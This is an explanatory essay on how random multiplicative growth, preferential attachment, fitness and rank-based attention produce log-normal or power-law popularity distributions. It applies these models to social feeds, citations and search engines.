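In the earlier example, g is 0 and v is 0.405. If posts stop growing at random times, after 30 steps on average, instead of all stopping at exactly 30, r is 1/30 and γ is about 1.64. The standard deviation of log popularity is still 2.2, but about 1 post in 700 exceeds 10,000 times its starting popularity under the double Pareto, compared with about 1 in 60,000 under the log-normal.

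In *The Double Pareto-Lognormal Distribution*, Reed and Jorgensen (2000) also let the starting sizes follow a log-normal distribution. The result has a log-normal middle and a power law at each end, with the same tail exponents as before. They reported excellent fits to incomes, the populations of settlements and the sizes of oil fields. *Determination of Pareto exponents in economic models driven by Markov multiplicative processes* (2017) extends Reed's mechanism to growth shocks that depend on earlier ones, as the hourly shocks to a post's growth presumably do.

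For a feed, the relevant length of time may be how long an item keeps circulating rather than how long ago someone posted it. Posts from the same morning can circulate for very different lengths of time. If they all have the same constant chance per hour of ceasing to circulate, these durations are exponentially distributed even though the posts are equally old.

Whether mixing ages produces a power law depends on how these times are distributed. In *Deformation of power law in the double Pareto distribution* (Yamamoto, Bando and colleagues, 2024), ages are uniform, meaning every age between zero and some maximum is equally common. The upper tail then falls slightly faster than the log-normal for the oldest items, so mixing ages does not produce a power law. A platform would have uniform ages if its upload rate had been constant since launch and nobody deleted anything.

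A more general result explains why. Yamamoto, Bando and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Brownian motion with random observation time*, show that when an item starts at X_0 and grows for a random time T,

E[X^k] = X_0^k · E[e^(sT)], where s = kg + k²v²/2

and E stands for the average. A power law has infinite averages for every k of γ − 1 or more. But if T has a maximum, the right-hand side is finite for every k, so a true power-law tail is impossible. Gamma-distributed ages, which can have a peak instead of declining from zero, have no maximum. They give the same exponent as exponential ages, apart from a slowly changing logarithmic factor.

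Items can't be older than their platform, so an age mixture can at most produce a power law up to some size, though that size may be large. With steady growth of 5% a week, the tail on a five-year-old platform could follow a power law up to about 440,000 times the starting popularity.

### Floors and running totals

A floor also turns log-normal growth into a power law. Mitzenmacher illustrates this with a version of the economist David Champernowne's 1953 model of incomes. In each period, an income doubles with probability 1/3 and halves with probability 2/3. With no floor, incomes tend to a log-normal distribution that keeps widening as its median falls. But if incomes at the lowest level m stay there instead of halving, the distribution settles with half of all people at the lowest level, a quarter at the next, an eighth at the one above that, and so on. The share with an income of at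 least x is m/x, so γ is 2.

In general, if growth in the upper tail follows Gibrat's rule and the distribution settles down, γ satisfies

E[F^(γ−1)] = 1.

In Champernowne's example, the average factor is (1/3 × 2) + (2/3 × 1/2) = 1, which again gives γ = 2. Gabaix derives another useful formula for items that grow randomly above a floor m while their average size x̄ stays constant:

γ = 1 + 1 / (1 − m/x̄).

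The exponent γ is 2.11 when the floor is a tenth of the average and 3 when it is half the average, so a higher floor means less concentration. A very low floor brings γ close to 2 but never below it, so this version of the model can't explain the exponents below 2 that Strauss and colleagues found for creators' earnings.

It is not obvious what the floor would be on a feed. A post's total views can't fall, so a floor under the total would have no effect. A floor makes more sense for a quantity that can fall, such as a post's views per day or its share of all views. A creator with a loyal audience might have such a floor, as might a post on a platform that guarantees every post some minimum exposure.

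The same problem affects Gibrat's rule itself. Factors below one make sense for daily views but not for totals, so the rule gives a log-normal for the views items receive on a particular day. The total is a sum of such days, and it can behave quite differently. If daily views fluctuate but decline on average, the eventual total is the first day's views multiplied by

1 + F_1 + F_1F_2 + F_1F_2F_3 + …

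Harry Kesten's theorem, which Gabaix uses for random growth with an added amount each period, also covers this sum. The total has a power-law tail whose γ satisfies the same equation as before, E[F^(γ−1)] = 1. If the daily factors are log-normal with a median of 0.9, and their logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.4, γ is about 2.3. This tail can arise even when all the items start equal on the same day, with no floor and no competition. *Power-law and log-normal avalanche size statistics in random growth processes* describes a similar switch in a minimal model, where the mean and variance of the growth rate determine whether the distribution becomes stable, possibly with a power-law tail, or is a log-normal that never settles.

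However, this power law takes time to develop. Views over a post's first seven days are a sum of only seven daily terms, and such a sum has no power-law tail when the growth factors are log-normal.

### Fits to online popularity

Researchers have fitted several of these distributions to data from social platforms, mostly from before the current generation of feeds. *How a "Hit" is Born* (2007) surveys popularity data from many fields and finds that a log-normal very often fits the whole distribution much better than a power law. Earlier researchers had mostly looked at the upper tail alone. The log-normal fit supports multiplicative growth as a description of typical items, but the double Pareto-lognormal also predicts a log-normal middle, so a good overall fit doesn't establish the shape of the tail.

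In *A Framework for Quantitative Analysis of Cascades on Networks* (2010), the double Pareto-lognormal gave the best fit to the number of cascades on Digg, a site where users voted for news stories. Cascades are the chains along which votes spread between users. The upper tail had γ = 3.8, which is much steeper than in most claims about online popularity. The researchers suggested a link to random growth based on the fit, but they didn't test the growth process itself. *Social Contagion* (2012) reports that the sizes of cascades fit well to a log-normal or a stretched exponential, which has a thinner tail than a power law. A power law describes only a small part of the tail.

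The double Pareto-lognormal did worse on Twitter. At first glance it seems to fit the data on users, but the 2014 paper *Aggregate Characterization of User Behavior in Twitter* rejects it in favour of another distribution. The two fit the upper tail equally well, so the rejection rests on the rest of the distribution and is not evidence against a power-law tail.

*Modeling the Interplay Between Individual Behavior and Network Distributions* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2015) is the most direct attempt to connect growth with how popularity is distributed. It studies 4.6 billion posts over four months on Tencent Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service. In its model, each user who shares a post raises the post's next count of shares by some factor, and each user who doesn't lowers it. The paper reports that the number of shares a post gets at any one time is log-normal, while totals over the whole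 period follow a power law. Random growth with random stopping would produce this pattern.

Their derivation is less convincing than the pattern. They define a post's total as the sum of its shares over time but calculate the distribution of shares at a single, exponentially distributed moment, which is a different quantity. The exponent in their theorem also differs from the one at the end of its proof. The power law in the totals might instead come from adding up fluctuating counts, as in Kesten's theorem, or from differences in how appealing the posts were.

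There is less evidence about modern recommender systems. *Popularity Bias Alignment Estimates* (Lyubinin, 2025) cites earlier work in which item popularity departs from a pure power law and names the log-normal and the double Pareto-lognormal as alternatives. The paper gives bounds that hold for any popularity distribution, but it does not test which distribution is right.

### Other causes of a change in shape

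A researcher who samples posts from one week and later samples everything on the platform could find a log-normal the first time and a power law the second, purely because the second sample mixes posts of different ages. Changes in growth rates can have similar effects. Suppose earnings grew steadily with the age of an account, and let r/g be the growth rate of the number of creators divided by the growth rate of each creator's earnings. A 24% drop in r/g would then produce the whole fall in γ that Strauss and colleagues found on Instagram between 2021 and 2024. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the exponents alone are not enough to rule it out.

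Chen and colleagues used seven-day counts, which remove differences in age, and Gibrat's rule would explain why Kuaishou's counts were closer to a log-normal than to a power law. But a fixed period does not remove differences in growth rates. If items of the same age grow steadily at rates that follow an exponential distribution with mean ḡ, their popularity after time t follows a power law with exponent γ = 1 + 1/(ḡt). γ is 2 if log popularity has risen by 1 on average, and 1.5 if it has risen by 2. Normally distributed growth rates would produce a log-normal instead. An engagement-ranked feed could therefore create a power law by making appealing posts grow much faster than others, even if it ignored how popular they already were.

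Tracking how items grow gives better evidence than the final distribution, but only if it measures more than average growth. Gibrat's rule and preferential attachment both predict the proportional growth of the cloned YouTube videos. Under Gibrat's rule, the average percentage gain is the same for all items, so more popular items gain more on average.

The two processes differ in whether growth rates vary less for large items than for small ones. Gabaix notes that in Herbert Simon's 1955 model, an early form of preferential attachment, a large item's gains come from many independent arrivals, which average out. The standard deviation of its growth rate falls with the square root of its size, so it should be a tenth as large for a video with 10,000 views as for one with 100. Under Gibrat's rule, the standard deviation is the same for both videos. Gabaix considers Simon's prediction almost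 certainly wrong for cities and firms, and recommends checking it for web sites.

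## When preferential attachment produces a power law, and when it does not

Simon's model belongs to a family of processes in which popular items gain most of the new attention. The oldest dates from 1925, when the statistician Udny Yule tried to explain why a few plant genera contain very many species. According to Mitzenmacher, Yule assumed that new species arise by mutation, so a genus with more species produces new ones faster, and that a mutation occasionally starts a new genus. Simon generalized the argument in 1955 to word frequencies, city populations, incomes and the number of papers scientists publish. Derek de Solla Price applied it to citations between scientific papers, called it cumulative advantage, and published a general theory in 1976. In 1999, Barabási and Albert's *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* used the same idea to explain links between web pages, and their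 term, preferential attachment, is now the usual one.

The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot offered an early alternative to Simon's explanation. He derived a power law for word frequencies without preferential attachment, by assuming that a language conveys as much information as possible for the effort it takes. He and Simon argued about it in a heated exchange of papers.

### Deriving the exponent

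Suppose that at each step one new item appears with no views, and one view arrives. With probability ε, the view goes to an item picked at random. Otherwise, it goes to an item with probability proportional to the views that item already has. Mitzenmacher derives the exponent by tracking X_j, the number of items with exactly j views. This number rises when an item with j − 1 views gains one and falls when an item with j views gains another:

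dX_j/dt = [ε + (1 − ε)(j − 1)] · X_(j−1)/t − [ε + (1 − ε)j] · X_j/t.

After many steps, each group makes up a constant share c_j of all items. Substituting X_j = c_j · t and rearranging gives

c_j / c_(j−1) = 1 − (2 − ε) / [1 + ε + (1 − ε)j].

For large j, the right-hand side is close to 1 − [(2 − ε)/(1 − ε)]/j. Under a power law with exponent γ, the same ratio is close to 1 − γ/j. Therefore

γ = (2 − ε)/(1 − ε) = 1 + 1/(1 − ε).

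With ε = 0.2, γ is 2.25. As ε approaches zero, γ approaches 2 but never falls below it. The result is the same if many views arrive for each new item, as long as the ratio of views to items stays constant.

A less exact derivation shows where the power law comes from. Once an item has many views, it gains new ones at an expected rate of (1 − ε)k/t, where k is its current view count and t is the current step, so its count grows in proportion to t^(1−ε). An item that arrived at step t_i has therefore grown by a factor of about (t/t_i)^(1−ε). This factor is more than x for items that arrived before about step t·x^(−1/(1−ε)). Because items arrive steadily, the share of items that have grown more than x-fold is about x^(−1/(1−ε)), which is a power law in x.

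The earlier formula for items of different ages, γ = 1 + r/g, gives the same answer. In percentage terms, each popular item's views grow 1 − ε times as fast as the number of items, so r/g = 1/(1 − ε). γ cannot fall below 2 because items share a limited supply of views, and no item's views can keep growing faster than the total.

γ can fall below that minimum if views grow faster than the number of items. For example, if views grow by 10% a week, the number of items grows by 5%, and all views after an item's first go to items in proportion to their existing views, γ is 1.5. The exponents just below 2 for Patreon earnings therefore rule out preferential attachment with a steady ratio of attention to creators, but not versions in which attention grows faster than the number of creators.

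Preferential attachment does not require anyone to know how popular each item is. *Citation Statistics From 110 Years of Physical Review* (Redner, 2005) describes an author who picks a random paper and then cites either that paper or one of its references. A paper with twice as many citations appears in twice as many reference lists, so it is twice as likely to be found through one. On a social platform, users who pick a random acquaintance and watch something that person shared would produce a similar effect, even if the platform displayed no view counts.

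### Why Barabási and Albert get 3

In Barabási and Albert's model, each new node arrives with m links to existing nodes, and an existing node attracts links in proportion to all the links it has, including those it made itself. Each link counts at both ends, so after t steps the nodes have 2mt link ends between them. A node with k links then gains new ones at a rate of

m · k/(2mt) = k/(2t).

Its links grow with the square root of time, which gives γ = 3. Their simulation gave 2.9 ± 0.1.

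Existing nodes receive only half of the new link ends, because the new nodes hold the other half. If popularity means incoming links alone, the model is equivalent to setting ε at 0.5, which also gives a γ of 3. Price's version counts one extra citation for every paper so that uncited papers can be cited, which makes A(k) proportional to k + 1. Its exponent γ is 2 + 1/m, where m is the average number of references per paper. With ten references per paper, γ is 2.1.

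The exponent therefore depends on how much attention reaches items regardless of their popularity. Barabási and Albert reported exponents of 2.1 for web links, 2.3 for film actors, 3 for citations and about 4 for a power grid. They suggested modifications to their model to explain values other than 3. Because such modifications can produce almost any exponent above 2, observing one in that range is weak evidence for preferential attachment.

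Huberman and Adamic, in *Novelty and Social Search in the World Wide Web*, used the exponent to estimate how often web users follow recommendations. They assumed that users either find a new site themselves, with probability ν, or follow a recommendation to a site in proportion to its number of past visitors. This gives the formula above with ν in place of ε. They estimated γ at 2.03 ± 0.05 for America Online users on one day in December 1997, and concluded that at least nine in ten users who visited new sites were following recommendations. But they got γ from a straight-line fit, and Clauset and colleagues later rejected a pure power law for similar data. Huberman and Adamic also noted that one day's data should give a lower exponent than two months' data, because people visit some sites daily and others rarely. The exponent would then partly depend on the length of the observation period.

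### How it differs from multiplicative growth

Preferential attachment and Gibrat's rule both make expected growth proportional to size, but under preferential attachment large items grow steadily, so luck matters mostly at the start.

Among items of the same age, linear preferential attachment does not produce a power law. *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks* (Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz) solved the linear model for each age separately and found that the number of links follows a geometric distribution, which has a thin tail. The power law appears only when items of many ages are combined. In a geometric distribution with a large average, the top 0.1% of items would have about 0.8% of the total. In Kuaishou's seven-day counts, the top 0.1% had 58.8%. Linear preferential attachment among equally appealing videos of the same age cannot produce that much inequality.

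Linear preferential attachment also can't easily explain how two equally appealing posts with 40 and 5 early views end up with 200,000 and 300. The ratio between them should stay near 8 to 1, and the probability that it would become as extreme as 200,000 to 300 is less than one in 100 million. Only the absolute gap tends to widen, which is the sense in which Barabási and Albert write that initial differences increase.

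A lasting power law requires both preferential attachment and a steady arrival of new items. When Barabási and Albert kept adding nodes but linked them to existing ones at random, the distribution became exponential. With preferential attachment but a fixed number of nodes, a power law appeared at first but did not last.

### Age and fitness

If all items are equally appealing, the oldest should be the most popular. With ε = 0.2, the 100th item on a platform would have about 40 times as many views as the 10,000th. Adamic and Huberman (2000), in *Comment to ‘Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks’*, tested this on a crawl of 260,000 web sites, where the number of incoming links followed a power law with γ = 1.94. They looked up when 120,000 of the sites had been registered and found a correlation of only 0.03 between a site's age and its number of links.

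They accepted that sites probably gain links in proportion to those they already have, but argued that growth rates must vary between sites, so an exciting site from 1999 would soon overtake a bland one from 1993. Their theory of random growth allows for such differences and can produce any γ above 1.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks if it was calculated from raw link counts, because a few enormous sites dominate the calculation when γ is near 2. Even if the web had grown exactly by linear preferential attachment, with the number of sites rising exponentially, the correlation would typically be only about 0.1 to 0.2. Correlating age with the logarithm of the link count would be a sharper test, because under the same growth the result should be well above 0.5 if every site starts with one link.

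Barabási, Albert, Jeong and Bianconi replied in *Power-Law Distribution of the World Wide Web* (2000) that the predicted effect of age would emerge if Adamic and Huberman averaged the sites of each age. They had no access to the web data, so they demonstrated this with 392,340 film actors. Individual actors showed no obvious pattern, but the average number of co-stars rose with career length to the power 0.49, close to the 0.5 their model predicts. The averages suggest that age helps, but they do not show that it determines who is at the top. Barabási and his colleagues conceded this by attributing the scatter to individual differences in growth and proposing to add fitness to the model.

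Bianconi and Barabási, in *Competition and multiscaling in evolving networks*, worked out this version. Each item i has a fixed fitness η_i and attracts the next link with probability

η_i k_i / Σ η_j k_j.

An item that arrived at time t_0 then grows in proportion to (t/t_0)^(η/C), where η is its fitness and C depends on the fitness of all the items. If fitness is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, C is 1.255 and the tail has an exponent of 2.255, apart from a slowly changing logarithmic factor. If the first item has a fitness of 0.3, an item with a fitness of 0.9 that arrives 1,000th overtakes it when there are about 31,600 items.

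Adding fitness also makes the model compatible with Kuaishou's seven-day counts, because videos of the same age have log-normal popularity if their growth rates are normally distributed. But then most of the inequality among those videos comes from differences in fitness rather than luck.

With some fitness distributions, a few items keep a fixed share of all links however large the network grows. In *Bose-Einstein condensation in complex networks*, Bianconi and Barabási treat this condensation as a separate phase of the model from those in which early or fit items merely do better. It occurs when very fit items are rare enough. If the density of items with fitness η is proportional to (1 − η)^λ and λ is more than 1, then by their earlier formula ordinary items receive only a fraction 1/λ of new links, and the rest go to items at the very top of the fitness range. When λ = 2, those few items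 receive half of the new links.

### When attachment is not linear

Krapivsky and colleagues also examined what happens when A(k) is proportional to k^α with α different from 1. They found three very different outcomes.

| Attachment | Popularity distribution | Size of the largest item among t items |
|---|---|---|
| Sublinear, α < 1 | Stretched exponential | Grows like (ln t)^(1/(1−α)) |
| Linear for large k | Power law, γ > 2 | Grows like t^(1/(γ−1)) |
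| Superlinear, α > 1 | One item has links from almost all others | Grows like t |

Sublinear attachment produces a stretched exponential, which eventually falls faster than a power law or a log-normal, so it limits how dominant the top items become. Superlinear attachment makes one item dominant. If α is greater than 2, every later item may link only to the first one, and at α = 3 the chance of this is 27%.

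Attachment must be linear for popular items to produce a power law. It need not be linear for unpopular items, but their attachment rates still affect the exponent. Krapivsky and colleagues considered a case where A(k) is ak for items with at least two links and 1 for items with only one. With a = 1, attachment is exactly linear and γ is 3. With a = 2, items with a single link are relatively less attractive, and γ falls to 2.62. A platform could therefore change the exponent of the tail by changing only how it treats new posts.

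These results describe very large networks. In finite ones, the distribution can look like a power law even when α is not exactly 1. *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth* (2018) reports that if α is only slightly above 1, the power law can persist over a vast range before the largest items take over. Krapivsky and colleagues warn that values of α between 0.8 and 1 are hard to distinguish by looking at the distribution of links. They compared their formulas with a data set of 783,339 papers, the most cited of which had 8,904 citations, and found that the data fitted both sublinear attachment with α near 0.86 and a power law with γ near 2.5.

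Slightly superlinear exposure, however, could explain a gap between two particular posts that linear exposure cannot. If α is 1.19 and random variation averages out, a post with 40 views reaches 200,000 at about the time an equally appealing post with 5 views reaches 300.

### Measuring the attachment function

Because the shape of the tail is a poor guide to the process, researchers have tried to measure A(k) directly from the growth of networks. Jeong, Néda and Barabási, in *Measuring preferential attachment for evolving networks*, recorded how many links each node had at one time and then counted the new links that nodes with each k received over a short later period. If m(k) new links go to the n(k) nodes that started with k links, the estimate is

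A(k) ∝ m(k)/n(k).

Suppose that over the next hour, posts with 10 views gain 2 more on average, while posts with 100 views gain 20. Attachment is then linear. If the posts with 100 views gain only 12, attachment is sublinear, with an exponent α of about 0.78.

Jeong and colleagues found α of 0.95 for citations to physics papers, 1.05 for connections between parts of the internet, 0.81 for film actors and 0.79 for co-authors in neuroscience. Sublinear attachment, with α below 1, should produce a stretched exponential distribution, but a power law fitted the actor and co-author data better. Jeong and colleagues suggested that new links between existing members explained the discrepancy, because those links followed a nearly linear rule among actors and far outnumbered links from newcomers.

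A long measurement period distorts the result, because an item that starts with 3 views and ends with 300 is treated as having 3 throughout. Newman, in *Clustering and preferential attachment in growing networks*, avoided this by updating the counts after every new paper. He weighted each new link by N/n_k, where N is the number of scientists in the network at that moment and n_k is the number who have k collaborators. Attachment rose almost linearly up to about 150 collaborators in physics and 600 in biomedicine, and then fell. He thought it fell because nobody can work with an unlimited number of people.

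Part of that fall may be an artefact. Thong Pham and colleagues later found that Newman's formula underestimates A(k) for large k. In many time steps, no node has exactly k links, so no node with k links can gain another. The formula should exclude these steps from the average for that k, but it includes them, which lowers the estimate.

Studies of the same subject also report different exponents. *The Matthew effect in empirical data* (2014) reviews physics citation studies with α estimates of 0.95, about 1, and 1.25 to 1.3. In theory, the low end of this range produces a stretched exponential, and the high end produces near-total domination by one paper.

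Online networks vary at least as much. In *Preferential Attachment in Online Networks*, Kunegis, Blattner and Moser (2013) measured attachment in 47 networks of seven types, including ratings, messages and song listening. Within each of six types, α was consistently above 1 or consistently below 1. Attachment was sublinear for messages and online contacts, and superlinear for networks of interactions. They compared each item's link count when 75% of the links were in place with the number of links it received afterwards. This is a very coarse time step, and they did not separate attachment from fitness.

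Ignoring fitness, here a post's appeal, can make preferential attachment appear where none exists. If posts differ in appeal and each gets views at a constant rate that depends on its appeal alone, posts that already have many views are more appealing on average, so they also gain more views later. If appeal follows a gamma distribution, the average gain is exactly proportional to the current view count k plus a constant. A researcher would then measure linear preferential attachment even though past views have no effect on future ones.

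*PAFit* (2017), a software package for this kind of data, addresses the problem by estimating A(k) and every item's fitness together. In a simulated network with a true α of 0.5, it estimated 0.517 (stated range 0.510 to 0.524). The range narrowly missed the true value, but estimating attachment or fitness alone gave visibly worse results. Joint estimation can't always separate the two, however. When a batch of posts goes up together and receives views at a steady total rate, linear preferential attachment and gamma-distributed appeal give exactly the same probability to every possible sequence of views.

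### The citation paradox

Physics citations are the best-documented case of what looked like linear preferential attachment failing to produce a power law. Redner studied 110 years of the *Physical Review* journals, covering 353,268 papers and 3.1 million citations between them. Papers gained new citations almost in proportion to those they already had, especially papers with fewer than 150 citations, which were nearly all of them. Yet the distribution of citations was closer to a log-normal, which Redner called a paradox. He noted that attachment slightly weaker than linear would produce a log-normal, but in his data attachment appeared, if anything, slightly stronger than linear.

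In *A Preferential Attachment Paradox*, Sheridan and Onodera (2017) reanalysed the same records, first testing the distribution with the methods of Clauset and colleagues. The best-fitting power law, with γ = 2.87 above 44 citations, failed the plausibility test. A log-normal fitted the whole range better but also failed. Above 20 citations, however, a log-normal with σ = 1.76 was plausible. Citations are therefore only approximately log-normal overall, but the log-normal description holds in the tail, where the difference from a power law matters most.

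They then repeated Redner's measurement of attachment. He had counted how often papers from earlier decades were cited in 2000 and plotted the results on ordinary axes, where they looked straight. On logarithmic axes, the same data curved. A power of k with α = 0.90 still described the papers from the 1990s reasonably well, but no single exponent fitted the older groups well.

Finally, they measured attachment with Newman's method and Pham's correction, treating each new paper as a separate time step. They compared two formulas:

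A(k) ∝ (k + 1)^α and A(k) ∝ (k + 1) / (1 + c log(k + 1)).

The second is Redner's weaker form of attachment. They also repeated the comparison with coarser time steps. The table gives the Akaike information criterion for each fit, a score that rewards accuracy and penalizes extra parameters. Lower scores are better, and they are comparable only within a row.

| Time step | (k + 1)^α | (k + 1) / (1 + c log(k + 1)) |
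|---|---|---|
| Each paper | −4,174 | −15,056 |
| Day | −7,262 | −12,434 |
| Month | −6,548 | −7,716 |
| Year | −4,207 | −3,887 |

The second formula fit the data clearly better when the time steps were short, but its advantage shrank as the steps got longer, and with yearly steps the simple power of k fit better. A researcher with only yearly data would have chosen the wrong formula and expected the wrong distribution.

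The argument from age explains why the second formula leads to a log-normal. For large k, an item's growth rate is proportional to k/(1 + c ln k), so ln k grows more and more slowly as the item becomes popular. Solving for k and assuming that new items arrive steadily, the share of items with at least k citations is approximately

exp(−b[ln k + (c/2)(ln k)²]),

where b depends on how many citations new papers make. Without the squared term, this would be a power law with γ = 1 + b. With it, the curve bends like the tail of a log-normal with σ = 1/√(bc). The curve that Redner fitted to the citations has exactly this form, with b = 0.40 and c = 0.8. That makes σ about 1.77, very close to the 1.76 that Sheridan and Onodera found by fitting the tail directly.

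The match is worse for attachment itself. With c = 0.8, the local value of α should be about 0.72 at 10 citations, 0.83 at 100 and 0.88 at 1,000. But when Sheridan and Onodera fitted a single α to each of four periods between 1901 and 2000, using the finest time steps, they got 0.97, 0.94, 1.05 and 1.06. Papers with more than 150 citations gained citations faster than the second formula predicts, which may have raised the estimates. Their greater appeal could explain this, since the analysis did not allow for fitness. Sheridan and Onodera compared only two formulas, so another could fit better than either.

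Even so, their result weakens the common inference that a log-normal must come from random multiplicative growth, because attachment slightly weaker than linear can also produce one. It also weakens the common inference that an α near 1 guarantees a power law. The result suggests that if exposure used to grow slightly less than in proportion to a post's popularity, a new ranking system that made it proportional could cause the conjectured shift from a log-normal to a power law, even if the feed changed little.

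### What a feed study would have to measure

To detect such a change, a platform would need each post's view count at short intervals, not just a total after a fixed number of days. A post can collect most of its views within a day or two, so daily totals might be as misleading as yearly totals are for citations. The analysis should also compare posts of the same age, because a post that is still spreading and one that stopped long ago could have the same count but very different chances of gaining more views.

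Under linear attachment, a post with a million views gains new ones 1,000 times as fast as a post with 1,000 views. Under the second formula with c = 0.8, it gains them about 540 times as fast. With millions of posts, sampling error would not hide this nearly twofold difference between the formulas, but differences in the posts' appeal easily could.

The study would therefore have to record exposure and engagement separately. A(k) for views alone mixes what the ranker shows with what users choose to watch. If posts with the same response rate get exposure in proportion to their past counts, the ranker is a source of preferential attachment. If exposure instead depends only on response rate, the ranker is selecting for fitness. Response rates are hard to estimate for posts that few people have seen, and the posts shown most may also reach the users most likely to respond. A platform could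 avoid both problems by giving randomly selected new posts extra early views and checking whether they later get more exposure than the other new posts.

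## How ranking alone can concentrate exposure

Even a ranker that ignores past views can make popularity very unequal, because people pay more attention to the top of a list than to anything below it. In *Scale-free network growth by ranking* (2006), Fortunato, Flammini and Menczer used this idea to model network growth. In their model, an item's chance of getting the next view depends on its rank R, not directly on its view count, and is proportional to R^(−s), where the top item has rank 1. If s is 1, the second item is half as likely as the first to get the next view, and the tenth is a tenth as likely. They argued that people often know which of two things ranks higher without knowing by how much, as when a search engine lists results in order without showing their scores.

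### A power law from rank

The derivation is simplest when the oldest item always ranks first. Suppose m views arrive each time a new item appears. When there are t items, the item at rank R can expect

m · R^(−s) / (1 + 2^(−s) + … + t^(−s))

of those views. The denominator is the same for every item, so once the platform has grown to many times R items, the total for item R is close to A · R^(−s), where A does not depend on R. An item then has more than k views if its rank is better than (A/k)^(1/s). The share of such items is proportional to k^(−1/s), and the density exponent is one higher:

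γ = 1 + 1/s.

The same exponent appears if items keep a fixed fitness and the fittest ranks first. If a fraction ρ of all items are fitter than a given item, that item's rank is about ρt, so its attention is proportional to (ρt)^(−s). The factor t^(−s) is the same for every item, so relative attention is proportional to ρ^(−s). Whatever the distribution of fitness, the values of ρ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the share of items for which ρ^(−s) exceeds x is x^(−1/s). The fittest item gets the same attention whether it is twice as fit as the next or only slightly fitter.

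Ranking by popularity is harder to analyse because ranks can change, but Fortunato and colleagues got the same exponent for it in simulations. Janssen and Prałat (2009), in *Rank-Based Attachment Leads to Power Law Graphs*, later proved the formula for all three kinds of ranking when s is between 0 and 1.

A power law can therefore arise even when past popularity gives no advantage. Any positive s is enough, whereas preferential attachment needs A(k) to be linear for popular items. With a fixed fitness ranking, the power law appears even among items of the same age, where linear preferential attachment gives only a thin tail. Measuring A(k) among such items would not distinguish the two mechanisms, because lasting differences in exposure look like linear attachment, as differences in appeal can.

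However, the model assumes much of what it explains. It produces a power law in popularity because it starts with a power law in attention. It also requires the ranking to last long enough for the same items to keep benefiting.

Janssen and Prałat showed how much this persistence matters by ranking the newest item first, as a chronological feed does. Every item then starts at the top and sinks as others arrive, so none gets a lasting advantage, and the most popular of n items has only about ln n links. In the model, switching to a feed ranked by almost any lasting property of the posts would turn this thin tail into a power law. That would produce the conjectured kind of shift without preferential attachment, although the model's chronological feed spreads attention far too equally. Attention on Twitter was already extremely unequal under a chronological timeline, presumably because accounts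 differed in followers and users reshared some posts much more than others.

Where new items enter the ranking also matters. Janssen and Prałat gave each new item a random initial rank, which then changed only to make room for later arrivals. If all ranks were equally likely, or low ones were more likely, popularity followed the same power law. If new items tended to enter near the top, they drifted down as others entered above them, and a power law was unlikely. The threshold between these outcomes is sharp. In one case without a power law, a new item had a 10% chance of entering the top 1%, compared with 1% when all ranks were equally likely.

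### Condensation

The top items' share of attention depends heavily on s. The table gives shares of current attention under a single ranking, calculated from the R^(−s) rule.

| s | γ | Top item of 1,000 | Top ten of 1,000 | Top item of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.6% | 8% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 2 | 13% | 39% | 7% |
| 1.6 | 1.63 | 44% | 83% | 44% |

In the last row, a thousandfold increase in the number of items barely changes the top item's share. When s is greater than 1, the sum 1 + 2^(−s) + 3^(−s) + … approaches a finite limit. For s = 1.6 the limit is about 2.29, so the top item's share can't fall below 1/2.29, or about 44%, however many items there are. This is condensation, and here it occurs without any exceptionally fit items. When s is 1 or less, the sum grows without limit and the top item's share shrinks towards zero.

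Condensation leaves most items with almost no views. If a platform ranks a million items by age, with s = 1.6 and an average of one view per item, only about 3,400 items would have an expected view count of at least one. Janssen and Prałat excluded s above 1 from their analysis because a network in which almost no items gain links seemed unrealistic to them. But values of s above 1 allow γ below 2, which preferential attachment can't produce with a steady ratio of attention to items. An s of 1.25 would give the exponent of 1.80 that Strauss and colleagues estimated for creators on YouTube.

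A steep drop in attention down the ranking can also explain large gaps in views between equally appealing posts. With s = 1.6, a post that stayed at rank 1 would get 200,000 views in the time a post at rank 58 got 300.

The top-ranked post is not necessarily the best one. Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, simulated 100 million choices among 1,000 items of random quality. Some choices followed the popularity ranking and ignored quality, while the rest favoured better items. With s near 1, the average quality of the chosen items was highest when about 30% of choices followed the ranking. With s = 2, the ranking settled too early, often with mediocre items at the top.

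In *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets*, Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion about steep rankings. In their model, each user inspects a few items, drawn with probabilities that fall with popularity rank, and picks the best of them. When s was above 1, users needed to inspect only a few items each for popularity to match quality in the long run, although the best item monopolized the market. When s was between 0 and 1, they needed to inspect disproportionately many. The two results differ largely because many choices in the first model involve no judgement of quality, which lets early luck last, whereas every choice in the second involves some.

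### Search engines and popular pages

The value of 1.6 comes from web search, where researchers had already argued over whether ranking entrenches popular pages. Search engines ranked pages partly by their incoming links, and people tend to link to pages they have found. Frieze et al., in *The Influence of Search Engines on Preferential Attachment*, call this a potential "virtuous circle of limelight", though it would shut out new pages.

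Cho and Roy (2004), in *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, used two measurements to argue for entrenchment. Clicks on a result were proportional to its rank to the power −1.5, and a page's rank was proportional to its popularity to the power −1.5. Together, these make visits proportional to popularity to the power 2.25. A page that 90% of users like would then get about 140 times as many visits as one that 10% like, instead of 9 times as many.

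They compared this with a model in which people find pages only by following links, and visits are proportional to popularity. An excellent new page, initially liked by one user in 100 million, took about 25 units of time to become popular through links and 1,650 through search, 66 times as long. *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, which proposes partly randomizing search results, cites this delay as evidence of the problem.

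The factor of 66 depends heavily on the page's initial popularity. In the search model, the waiting time is roughly proportional to that popularity raised to the power −1.25. If ten users in 100 million had liked the page at first, the wait would have been about 93 units, only about four times as long as without search.

The popularity exponent also couldn't stay at 2.25. If popularity has a tail exponent γ, a page's rank is proportional to its popularity to the power −(γ − 1). Visits are proportional to rank to the power −s, so they are proportional to popularity to the power s(γ − 1). A single ranking by popularity drives γ towards 1 + 1/s, where this power is exactly 1. With s = 1.5, the web would become much more concentrated, with the top page getting about 38% of clicks rather than all of them.

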